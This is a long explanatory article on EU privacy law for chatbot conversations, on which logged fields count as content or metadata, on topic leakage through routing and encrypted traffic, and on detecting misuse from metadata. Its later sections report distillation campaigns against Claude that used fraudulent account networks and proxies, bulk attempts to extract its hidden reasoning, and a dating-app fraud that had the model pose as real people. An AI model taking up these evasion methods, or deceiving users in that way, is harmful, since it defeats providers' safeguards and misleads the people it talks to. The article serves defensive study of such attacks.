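The GDPR applies to personal data in prompts and responses whether or not the secrecy rules also apply. Its purpose limitation principle requires a provider to specify why it collects data and not to use the data later for an incompatible purpose. Users send prompts to get answers, so a provider that also searches them for misuse has to state that purpose openly.

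Under data minimisation, the provider may use only the data it needs for each purpose, which limits when it may read prompts. If the number and timing of requests were enough to catch a competitor copying a model, the provider would struggle to justify storing the text of everyone's conversations for that purpose.

The provider also needs a legal ground under the GDPR, and the obvious one for misuse detection is "legitimate interests". The provider must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the user's interests must not outweigh it. The GDPR's recitals mention fraud prevention and network security as examples. The main practical difference from the ePrivacy Directive is that a company can make this assessment itself, subject to challenge by regulators and courts, whereas the Directive generally requires the users' consent or legislation allowing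 the processing.

A provider's legitimate interests are not enough to justify processing special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinion and sexual orientation. The provider also needs an exception, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The GDPR's exception for data that a person has manifestly made public does not cover symptoms described in a private chat. The provider cannot separate chats that contain such data from the rest without first having a machine read them. According to a summary by the law firm Philip Lee, European regulators who investigated ChatGPT assessed how the GDPR applied to prompts and output separately from training on prompts.

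The EU Charter's right to private life applies whether or not a chat log is a "communication" under the Code, so a police demand for the log under EU law must meet the Charter's usual conditions. The Charter affects a company's own classifiers less directly, mostly by shaping how courts interpret the GDPR.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system works. Companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people confide in it. The Act also doesn't require most high-risk systems to log whole conversations, so records of times, software versions and errors might often be enough.

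Parts of this may change under the Digital Omnibus, which would also amend the Data Act and the AI Act (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The data protection part is still a proposal. The Council, where national governments vote, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It wants to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Under that position, a hashed account code would remain personal data for a provider that can trace it back to the account.

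According to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), the European Parliament's political groups still disagreed widely in early October. The Council was also moving towards a general permission to train AI on personal data, which campaign groups oppose. That permission would not in itself allow a provider to search conversations for misuse, because that is a different purpose.

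### Whether a scan by a machine is an interference

EU legislators took the view that software can breach the secrecy of messages on a messaging service even if no person reads them, so companies needed the temporary exemption to keep scanning for child sexual abuse material. That position weighs against the argument a provider might make that secrecy is unaffected if only software reads a message.

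The exemption, *Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2021), derogated from Articles 5(1) and 6(1) of the directive for this purpose only. A 2024 extension moved its end date to 3 April 2026. The Commission proposed two more years, but Parliament rejected the proposal on 26 March and the regulation lapsed.

The gap lasted almost four months. Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian record of EU legislation, dates the Council's new position to 2 July. A week later Parliament voted to exclude any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The Council agreed on 23 July, and the new permission, Regulation 2026/1881, appeared in the EU's Official Journal five days later. It runs until 3 April 2028.

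In the recitals to the *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), Parliament and Council describe voluntary detection and reporting as an interference with the rights of *all* users. Most users never send anything that a human reviewer would see, so for them the interference must lie in the automated scan. This fits the Court of Justice's 2020 judgment on automated analysis of traffic data. Some harmless-looking scans are hard to classify. For example, Zwenne puts a question mark beside spam filters on his slide about the ban on interception.

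The regulation permits companies to scan both content and traffic data, on conditions. A company must assess the effect on privacy in advance and consult the data protection authority, with a short transition for technology already in use. It must use the least intrusive technology available and publish its error rates every year. A person must confirm newly found material or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse, but must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content". The company still needs a legal ground under the GDPR, because the regulation doesn't supply one.

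If the secrecy rules covered chatbots, providers would need valid consent or new legislation for the safety checks they now run on all traffic. The derogation would not cover checks for fraud, hacking or biological weapons. It would be poorly suited even to detecting grooming, since a language model used as a classifier works by interpreting what the text means. If the rules don't cover chatbots, automated analysis of conversations is still processing of personal data, but a company can, on its own initiative, weigh that processing against the risk of misuse.

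Negotiations on permanent rules for child abuse material continue. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the privacy site anoni.net, describes a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants searches limited to known images and specific users, and approved in advance. The negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. They are due to meet on 8 December. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that important points were still unresolved six days before that date.

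### Proposals for a new secrecy right

The legal scholar Theodore Christakis (2026), in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, argues that people talk to chatbots as they might talk to a doctor or lawyer, while the law treats the conversation as an ordinary record. His study, published in June, is mostly about American law. It describes four ways users can lose control of their conversations: the provider reports them to the police, the state demands them, an opponent obtains them in a lawsuit, or a thief steals them.

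Lawsuits have already exposed conversations on a large scale. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give its opponents in a copyright case 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Within three months the demand had grown to more than 100 million, with identifying details removed. Nearly all belonged to people who had nothing to do with the case. Christakis also expects "reverse-prompt warrants", in which investigators would ask a provider to identify everyone who had typed a certain prompt, instead of naming a suspect. Deleting a conversation offers limited protection, because the authorities can ask the provider to preserve the data first.

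Christakis mainly argues that storage makes all four routes possible. Memory and connected tools make a chatbot more useful, but they give investigators, litigants and thieves more to find. He would refine existing law rather than replace it, and combine better rules with technical limits on what the provider can read.

The first part of the study, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), had proposed a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive conversations, in which the provider's own systems prevent it from reading the text, so users don't have to rely on a promise. Meta launched something similar for its assistant in WhatsApp on 13 May 2026. The chat runs on isolated hardware designed so that Meta cannot see into it. Knodel and Fábrega had argued a year earlier that such hardware is a substantial improvement on ordinary processing but cannot match the guarantees of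 end-to-end encryption.

People who call for secrecy can mean different protections. An "AI privilege", modelled on the one between lawyer and client, would keep conversations out of court but need not stop the provider from reading them. A duty like the one in Article 5(1) would restrict the provider, but the police could still get the text under a suitable law. Sealed Mode would leave little for either the provider or the police to read.

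The case for extending communications secrecy to AI conversations rests on how sensitive their content can be. Someone who asks a chatbot about a debt or an illness reveals much the same thing as in a letter to a friend, and providers themselves call these conversations "among the most sensitive information in your digital life". The free-expression argument for postal secrecy applies too. It also seems arbitrary to give a routine message to a colleague stronger legal protection than a personal disclosure to a chatbot.

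One objection is that the secrecy of letters was a rule for carriers, whereas an AI provider takes part in the conversation. A postal worker who delivers a threatening letter has not helped to write it, but a model that explains how to carry out the threat has contributed to the harm. A strict right would also cover a great deal of text that is not intimate, such as computer code and translated manuals. Christakis acknowledges the hardest problem with sealing conversations, which is that a provider cannot step in to prevent harm if it cannot see them.

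A limited duty of secrecy would meet some of these objections. It could let the provider's machines read a prompt to answer it, and let the provider search prompts for other purposes only if legislators have named them. The child abuse regulation shows that this is possible but can be slow. After more than four years of negotiation, EU institutions have still not agreed permanent rules for that one category of crime.

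## Which logged fields are content, and what the others reveal

Protecting the content of AI conversations more strongly than their metadata requires sorting the fields of a log into those two categories, and some fields fit neither. For example, a provider can stop storing prompts and responses but still keep a title, topic label or summary that software generated from them.

### One log record, sorted

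Suppose a woman uploads a draft agreement to a chatbot at two in the morning and asks whether her employer can dismiss her while she is pregnant. The chatbot's provider doesn't store prompts or responses, but its log might still contain entries like the fifteen invented ones below.

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a web search, and their arguments are the instructions it gives them. A router is software that reads a request and decides which model should answer it. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, which lets software find texts on similar subjects.

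The table shows whether each field meets two tests. A field meets the delivery test if the provider needs it to answer the request or charge for it. A field meets the disclosure test if it reveals what the user or the model said. The last column shows whether the field is metadata, content or *derived data*, which software produces by interpreting content.

| Field | Invented value | Does the service need it? | Does it reveal what they said? | Group |
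|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | customer 48213 | Yes | No | Metadata |
| IP address | 203.0.113.24 | Yes, until the answer arrives | No | Metadata |
| Time | 3 March, 02:14:07 | Yes | Barely | Metadata |
| Token counts | 2,912 in, 1,340 out | Yes, for billing | A little | Metadata |
| Model chosen | the larger of two | Yes | A little, if a router chose it | Metadata if the user chose it, derived if a router did |
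| Price | 4.1 cents | Yes | As much as the model and token counts | Same as the model |
| Tool names | file reader, web search | Yes | Partly | Derived |
| Tool arguments | dismissal during pregnancy notice period | Yes | Yes | Content |
| File name | redundancy_agreement_draft2.pdf | No, a number would do | Yes | Content |
| Fetched web address | example.org/rights/pregnancy/dismissal | Yes | Yes | Content |
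| Conversation title | Dismissal while pregnant | No | Yes | Derived |
| Routing label | employment law | Briefly | Yes | Derived |
| Embedding | 0.021, −0.114, 0.087 and so on | Only for search or memory | Yes, with suitable software | Derived |
| Classifier score | self-harm: 0.07 | No | Partly | Derived |
| Summary | Asks if employer can dismiss her during pregnancy | No | Yes | Derived |

Four of the fields (the tool arguments, web address, title and summary) mention the pregnancy in plain words, so deleting only the prompt would do little to protect this user's privacy.

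### The two tests and where they fail

American legal scholars have argued about this line for years, because US constitutional law has traditionally protected the inside of a letter but not the address on it. In *Applying the Fourth Amendment to the Internet* (2010), Orin Kerr proposed replacing the physical distinction between inside and outside with one between content and non-content. Non-content is roughly the information the network uses to deliver a message, so his distinction is close to the delivery test. The EU's definition of traffic data is based on similar reasoning.

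*The Content/Envelope Distinction in Internet Law* (Tokson, 2009) instead classifies data by what it discloses. Under this disclosure test, information that reveals the text or subject matter of a communication is content, even if a network also needs it for delivery.

The tests give different results for the web address in the record. The delivery test classes it as metadata because the website needs the whole address to return the right page. But the address also reveals what the conversation was about. A provider could keep only the site's name, which would reveal little if the site were a newspaper but would still give away the topic if it were an abortion clinic.

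*It's Too Complicated* (2016), by Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Susan Landau and Stephanie Pell, doubts that a line between content and metadata can work on the internet at all. The internet is built in layers, and each layer carries data from the layer above without needing to interpret it. The same data can therefore be content for one company and a delivery instruction for another. For example, the website receives the web address in the record as a request, the internet access company carries it as encrypted data, and the AI provider holds it as text that its own model wrote.

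A web address can also open the conversation itself. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, examined nine prominent AI services and found that several published conversation links that had no access control. An advertising company that received only the link could read the whole conversation.

The delivery test has a more basic problem with AI, which is that the prompt, the most private field in the exchange, passes because the provider needs it to produce an answer. The provider can also change which fields pass by changing what the service includes. If it adds a memory feature, it needs embeddings, and if it promises safe answers, it can argue that it needs classifier scores.

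The disclosure test has no obvious limit. The timestamp suggests that somebody was awake and worried, and a very long prompt suggests a pasted document. As software gets better at drawing inferences, more fields reveal something, and a strict version of the test would eventually classify the whole log as content.

### The case for a category of derived data

It also helps to ask how the provider obtained the field. Software can count tokens without interpreting the text, much as a postal clerk can weigh a sealed letter, but it has to interpret the text to write a title or topic label. A label stored outside the conversation can still reveal its content, just as a clerk who opened a letter and wrote "pregnancy, dismissal" on the envelope would reveal what the letter was about.

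Calling that note metadata implies that the provider did not open the letter. A company could then truthfully say that it stores no prompts and analyses "only metadata" while keeping a summary of every conversation. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* criticises a similarly "liberal" use of the word by advocates of mass surveillance, who present metadata as a less invasive alternative to content.

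Websites already mishandle conversation titles in this way. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot sites in May 2026 by creating accounts, entering ordinary and sensitive prompts, and recording what the browser sent out. On 21 sites the browser sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and on nine it sent prompts word for word. Tracking scripts routinely collect page titles. On a news site the title is a headline, but on a chatbot site it can be a description of the user's problem that the site generated from the prompt.

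Some of those trackers could also connect the title to a person. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that sent out titles or prompts, 11 also exposed the user's email address. Private modes seem to help. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of 20 popular chatbots, found that none of the private chats it tested exposed identity or content to outside companies.

A title or a score can outlast the answer and reach people who would never have seen the prompt. That is a reason for a separate category, even though the model has to read the prompt anyway to answer it. Anthropic, for instance, may keep the scores of a flagged chat for years after deleting its text.

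Another objection is that the category is too broad, since it includes both a single warning score and a full summary. These do differ in how much they can reveal. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, and a label chosen from 30 topics carries at most $\log_2 30$, or about five bits. A summary can carry hundreds. An embedding can carry enough to reconstruct a short text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

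The amount of information a field can hold is only a partial guide, though, because one bit is enough to record that someone is pregnant. The category is better understood as describing where a field came from. A user or regulator can learn from it that something read the conversation, but not how strictly the result should be protected. A brief fraud warning could then have looser rules than a summary without either being mislabeled as envelope data.

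### The precedent of telephone records

An observer can still infer topics from the fields that remain after removing content and derived data. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell showed this for telephones in *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016). They collected call and text-message records, without the content, from 823 volunteers who had installed an app, and used public sources to match the phone numbers to people and businesses.

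One volunteer had received a long call from a cardiology group, spoken to a medical laboratory and called a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. The researchers inferred an irregular heartbeat and confirmed it from public information. Another had repeatedly called a gun dealer and a manufacturer's support line, and owned the type of rifle the researchers had guessed. These were selected cases, so they show that such inferences are possible but give little evidence of how often they would be right. They also illustrate the reasoning behind the European rulings that treat sets of traffic data as sensitive.

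Telephone records are revealing mostly because each number identifies a different person or business. In an AI log, the other party is always the provider, so an account name, a time and a token count reveal less about the subject of a conversation than a dialled number often does. The fields most like a dialled number are the websites the model visited, the tools it used and, if a router chose the model, which model answered.

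### Topics inferred from the choice of model

Many companies send requests through a gateway, which passes them to one of several models and keeps a record for billing and monitoring. A gateway with a router can save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) tested whether those choices reveal sensitive topics to someone who never sees the text.

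Chen surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms and found at least six that could record the caller, time and model of each request with content logging switched off. Some recorded these details by default. In organisations that use the gateway OpenRouter, every member can see the model, cost and timing of every other member's requests. An employer could therefore try to work out which employees often ask about their health, while the employees believe that switching off content logging protects them.

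For the experiment, Chen took 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations and ran them through two open-source routers. Each router chose between a stronger and a weaker model, with the threshold set so that half of non-sensitive requests went to the stronger one. Because sensitive requests also tend to differ in length, Chen compared them with ordinary requests of similar length:

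$$\text{gap} = p_c - \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of requests in a sensitive category that reach the stronger model. The index $k$ runs over ten length bands, $w_k$ is the share of the category's requests in band $k$, and $p_k$ is the share of ordinary requests in that band that reach the stronger model. A gap of zero means that the router sends the category's requests to the stronger model at the same rate as ordinary requests with the same mix of lengths.

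RouteLLM, one of the two routers, sent about 35% of harassing messages to the stronger model, compared with 54% of ordinary messages of similar length. The gap was the same size for messages about self-harm, but sexual messages reached the stronger model 10 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. The other router sent all of these categories to the stronger model less often than ordinary messages, though its gap for self-harm was too small to distinguish from zero on new prompts. An observer therefore has to learn how a particular router behaves before inferring anything about messages from its choices.

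The harassment figure excludes prompts that appeared in the exploratory data, because public chat collections contain many copies of the same prompt. With the repeats included, the gap was 32 points.

A single routing decision often adds little to what the length already reveals. Chen measured this with the AUC, the probability that an observer ranks a random sensitive request above a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing. Token counts alone gave an AUC of 0.78 for harassment, and knowing which model handled the request raised that by only about 0.01. The gain was about 0.05 for self-harm and 0.11 for medical questions. For harassment, token counts, which almost everyone would call metadata, were more revealing than the routing decision, even though that decision is derived from the content.

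Routing decisions, counted across a user's requests, can hint at what the user asks about. Chen tried to separate people whose requests were at least 20% medical from people who had asked nothing medical, using only how many of their first 20 requests went to the stronger model. This reached an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.54 for length alone, but missed the target of 0.75 that Chen had set in advance. The test included 179 people in the first group and 2,935 in the second, so a list of the highest-ranked users would include many who had asked nothing medical.

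A third router, which sorts requests by subject, was much worse for privacy. Its "health" label separated the same groups with an AUC of 0.92. That figure is probably too high, because the router's labels also helped choose which messages the study checked for medical content. All the medical results are also uncertain because the language models that labeled the messages were right only 70% to 75% of the time when they marked one as medical, below the 85% the study required. Even so, the difference between 0.71 and 0.92 suggests that a topic label can reveal much more than the name of a model.

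Chen proposes that, among requests of similar length, routers send the same share of every sensitive category to the stronger model. With the study's own labels, this cut the medical gap from 33 points to almost nothing, and in a separate benchmark it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. A lightweight classifier that a company could deploy only halved the gap. Even with the study's labels, the AUC for identifying people who often ask medical questions fell from 0.72 to 0.60, still above chance. The method also needs software to label each request by topic, and a company that logged those labels would make the problem worse.

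Simpler remedies did worse. Showing the finance department only totals instead of individual requests lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72. Chen also tried giving every user equal numbers of strong and weak answers by sending the first request of each pair to the model the router chose and the second to the other model. The totals then revealed nothing after an even number of requests, but anyone with the ordered log could ignore every second entry and recover an AUC of 0.73.

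Chen concludes that companies should treat the model field as "content-derived data". That is right if a router chose the model based on the prompt. If the user picked it from a menu, the field is ordinary metadata, so a log should record who or what chose the model.

### Topics inferred from encrypted traffic

An outsider can infer a conversation's topic without access to the log. Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the server sends a stream of small encrypted packets. Encryption hides the text in each packet but not its length, because the encrypted text is longer than the original by a constant amount. An internet service provider, or anyone watching a café's Wi-Fi, can record the sizes of the packets and the intervals between them.

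Researchers at Ben-Gurion University had already used packet lengths to reconstruct parts of encrypted answers, and Cloudflare changed its AI services after they reported the problem. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, tested whether traffic patterns also reveal the topic. They had a language model generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to the model they were testing. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, and repeated this for 28 models.

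For many of the models the classifiers were nearly perfect. Sizes were usually much more useful than timing. The researchers then projected the results to a network with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an attacker could identify a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

In a shorter account for the public, *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft cautions that these figures are projections limited by the amount of data. For several models, the projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among roughly 2,300 ordinary test questions would produce that drop. So "100%" means that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test too small to show how many it would raise in 10,000 conversations.

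The experiment also tested only single questions on one narrow topic. Longer conversations might give an attacker more data, while the variety of real traffic could make the task harder. *NetEcho (2025)* recovered approximate parts of the responses, not just their topics, but had more difficulty with the prompts.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues tested broader categories, such as summarising, writing code and mathematics, in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026). They hosted ten open models themselves and recorded 60,000 exchanges, so their results don't show how well commercial providers' later fixes work. Using only the response traffic, their classifier chose the right one of six categories 67% of the time on prompts it had not seen before, compared with 17% for guessing. Request size alone gave 52% accuracy, mainly because some kinds of prompt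 tend to be longer.

The total volume of the response gave only 37%. This is encouraging because providers normally need to log totals for billing, not the size and timing of each packet. A provider that kept the full packet sequence for troubleshooting would hold much more revealing metadata.

Metadata revealed more when agents were doing the work. Pouryousef and colleagues also had teams of agents work on ten kinds of task, from fixing software bugs to analysing contracts, and identified the right kind about 85% of the time. When they removed every feature based on size, they could still identify it 54% to 59% of the time from the rhythm of calls to the model. Tools and repeated model calls add structure to the traffic, so inferring the subject from metadata may become easier as more people use agents.

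### What reduces leakage, and what it costs

Protection against someone watching the network need not reduce a provider's ability to detect misuse, because the provider still has the true lengths and times on its servers. By November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes for Whisper Leak. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of text to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral does something similar. Other providers declined to act or did not respond.

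Padding reduced the attack's score on a Microsoft-hosted model from 97.5% to 92.9%, on a measure that combines catching the target with avoiding false alarms. Microsoft nevertheless considers the remaining attack impractical. That judgment is more reasonable than the high score makes it seem, because the experiment contained almost as many money-laundering questions as ordinary ones. An unprotected model with a similar score of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 1.5% when ordinary conversations outnumbered target ones 10,000 to one and the attacker tried to catch a fifth of the target conversations.

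Providers can also send tokens in batches, which hides each token's length but makes the answer appear in jumps. For most of the models McDonald and Bar Or tested, batches of five removed most of the risk. For GPT-4o mini, however, the score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and the researchers could not explain why. Injecting fake packets keeps the answer flowing smoothly but typically doubles or triples the traffic. It also left much of the pattern intact.

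None of this protects users from someone who can read the log. To protect them, a provider has to record less, which also leaves it less detail for detecting misuse.

Rounding the time to the nearest hour would hide when a user was awake and make it harder to rejoin records that the provider had stored separately. But it would also make 300 requests in five minutes look the same as 300 spread over an hour, which would remove a useful sign of the kind of automated jailbreaking Anthropic describes. The provider could count requests per minute before discarding the exact times, but it would have to decide in advance which patterns to count, because it could not search the log for new ones later.

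Token counts are also hard to round safely. The provider needs exact totals for billing but could perhaps round the count for each request. However, Chen's length-only observer reached 0.78 for harassment even with requests sorted into just 20 bands. Rounding would have to be very coarse to prevent that, and would then hide scripts that send hundreds of prompts of identical length.

Shorter retention limits how many past conversations someone can obtain by theft or court order. Gateways often keep metadata longer than content. By default, the self-hosted version of the Helicone gateway deletes prompts and responses after three months but sets no such limit for metadata. Another gateway, LiteLLM, never deletes its spending logs by default. A provider that deletes logs sooner may miss a slow misuse campaign or fail to connect a new account with one it banned months earlier.

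Deleting logs does less to prevent inferences about active users. In Chen's experiment, the AUC for identifying users who often ask medical questions was 0.68 after five requests, and rose only to 0.71 after 20 and 0.74 after 50. A busy user can send five requests in an afternoon, so even a log that the provider deletes every night could hold most of that signal.

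## Detecting misuse from metadata alone

The metadata that lets an observer guess a user's interests can also help a provider find misuse. A detector without access to text looks for accounts that behave unusually. This works best against misuse that takes many requests or accounts, and hardly works against a single dangerous question.

### How a detector works without text

The provider starts by building a baseline of each account's normal behaviour. Suppose an accountancy firm sends about 200 requests on a working day, all from one office, with a standard deviation of 40. One Sunday, its account sends 6,000 requests from a hosting company's servers abroad, which is 145 standard deviations above normal. The same volume might not stand out at a firm whose usage ranges from zero to 10,000 requests a day. A new account has no history, so the provider has to compare it with other new accounts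 of the same kind.

Next, software turns the log into features, which are numbers the detector can compare. These might include requests per minute, the regularity of the gaps between requests, the hours of use and the spread of prompt lengths. A script that fills in one template thousands of times tends to produce prompts of more similar length, at steadier intervals, than a person does. Other features come from the account, such as its age, payment card and network addresses.

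A count of refusals is also useful, since a user who is refused 40 times in an hour may be trying to get around the model's rules. But the model or a classifier has to read each prompt to refuse it, and if the model declines in ordinary prose, other software also has to read the response to recognise the refusal. The count is therefore data derived from content, and a provider that uses it is no longer working from metadata alone.

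The provider then links related accounts. It can treat each account as a point and draw a line between any two that share a payment card or an IP address, or that start and stop at the same moments. Rare matches should count for more, because two accounts on one home connection are probably related, while two of the 5,000 on a university's network probably aren't. Once the provider has a group, it recomputes the features for the whole group. A thousand accounts that each send 50 requests a day look ordinary separately, but together they send 50,000. A single bad link, such as a shared café IP address, may merge two unrelated groups.

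Finally, the provider combines the features into a score for each account and flags accounts that score above a threshold. To keep the false positive rate at about 0.1%, it can score accounts it believes to be legitimate and set the threshold so that only 0.1% of them exceed it. A lower threshold catches more misuse but flags more legitimate customers.

### Misuse that leaves a pattern

Metadata is well suited to detecting stolen credentials because the provider can compare new activity with the account's history from before the theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They stole several AI API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to a model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.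 A change in IP address, hours or volume of use could expose such a thief sooner, unless the owner's use is large and erratic enough to hide the change.

Networks of fake accounts are harder to find by checking each account separately. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards and pass their customers' requests through them. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it spread the requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, too few for any sensible limit on individual accounts to catch. Anthropic uses metadata to identify accounts in such networks, and tries to identify the organisation behind them before it acts.

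Metadata can expose fraud that doesn't show in the text. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users they were talking to real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented characters in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and according to Anthropic the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". However, most of the accounts belonged to reseller networks, which Anthropic often disrupts through its general checks for account abuse.

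Bursts of near-identical attempts are also visible in logs. One AI developer sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for rejected prompts with very similar meanings, but software has to read the prompts to do this. From metadata alone, a provider would see only a burst of requests, perhaps of similar length. A company sorting 12,000 invoices with one template would produce much the same metadata. The refusals would probably distinguish the two, but they depend on content.

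### How Anthropic found companies copying its models

Training a copy on a model's answers is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, points out that the copy's abilities depend partly on how many answers the copier obtains. Copiers therefore have good reason to send many requests, and a provider can see the volume of requests without reading their content.

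In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

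Metadata helped show which accounts belonged together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, had identical traffic patterns and coordinated their timing, as if software were spreading one large job across them. Metadata also helped identify who was responsible. Anthropic used what it calls "request metadata", a term it doesn't define, to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It checked the timing of MiniMax's activity against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

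The content of the prompts showed what the accounts were for. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is valuable training material. Others told it to act as an expert data analyst. A prompt like that looks harmless, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A retailer generating 100,000 product descriptions could produce a similar volume, so the evidence of copying came largely from the text. Anthropic may not need that evidence to close an account, though, because opening accounts under false identities breaks its rules whatever the prompts contain.

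Copiers have adapted to account linking. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections. Each of these removes something that would link the accounts. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool of accounts. Its request volume per account remained conspicuous. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each.

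Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data that copiers obtain by 90% to 99%. Metadata probably accounts for only part of this reduction, because most of the main defences either read content or restrict what a customer can get from the model. 许 (2026) describes these defences in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. New API accounts can no longer edit the earlier context of a conversation to draw out Claude's reasoning. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract that reasoning, with false positives below 0.1%, and accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

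### A copying detector that reads the queries

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) tests a detector that looks for attempts to copy a model in the overall pattern of requests. The detector does not work from metadata alone, because it reads every query, though it does not read the responses.

The detector turns each query into an embedding and collects 1,500 queries into a "window". These may come from one account or from many. It then compares the window with samples of past legitimate queries, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

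$$\text{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y)$$

Here $X$ is a legitimate sample and $Y$ is the new window. The function $k$ gives a high value to two queries with similar embeddings, and $\bar{k}$ is its average over pairs. If both sets contain the same mixture of subjects, queries are as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. A copier who repeatedly asks about one kind of material raises the result. The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results from comparing legitimate samples with one another, so they needed no examples of copying.

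The tests used 14 pairings of copying queries with legitimate ones, drawn from four published copying methods. The detector caught every window in which copying queries made up at least a quarter of the total, 93.7% of windows with a 10% share, and 59% of those with a 5% share. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of legitimate windows, or about six of the 2,100 tested. A rival method caught 70.5% of the windows with a 5% share, but wrongly flagged 14.2% of legitimate windows.

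Those results depend on having many queries. In a test on five of the pairings, with copying making up 5% of each window, the detector caught 74% of windows that held 1,500 queries but only 1% of those that held 100. A copier who spreads the work over thousands of accounts may never send enough queries from any one account to fill a window. The provider would have to link the accounts first, or combine many customers' queries in one window and then work out whose queries caused the alarm.

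Copiers could also choose queries that look more ordinary. When Liu and colleagues tested this on a single task, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. They expect that stronger attackers could do better.

A more serious problem is undetected copying in data the provider believes is legitimate. In a test where 5% of the reference queries were copying queries, the detector flagged 63% of legitimate windows and caught almost none of the windows with a 5% share of copying, because the reference data made a little copying look normal. A metadata-only detector could fail in the same way if its baselines included months of activity from undiscovered fake accounts.

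The legitimate queries in most of the pairings came from narrow collections, such as film reviews and news articles. A general chatbot's traffic is far more varied and changes over time, which would probably make copying harder to detect. The test also didn't use timestamps or account data, which the researchers suggest adding, so it doesn't show how well metadata alone can detect misuse.

### Misuse without an unusual pattern

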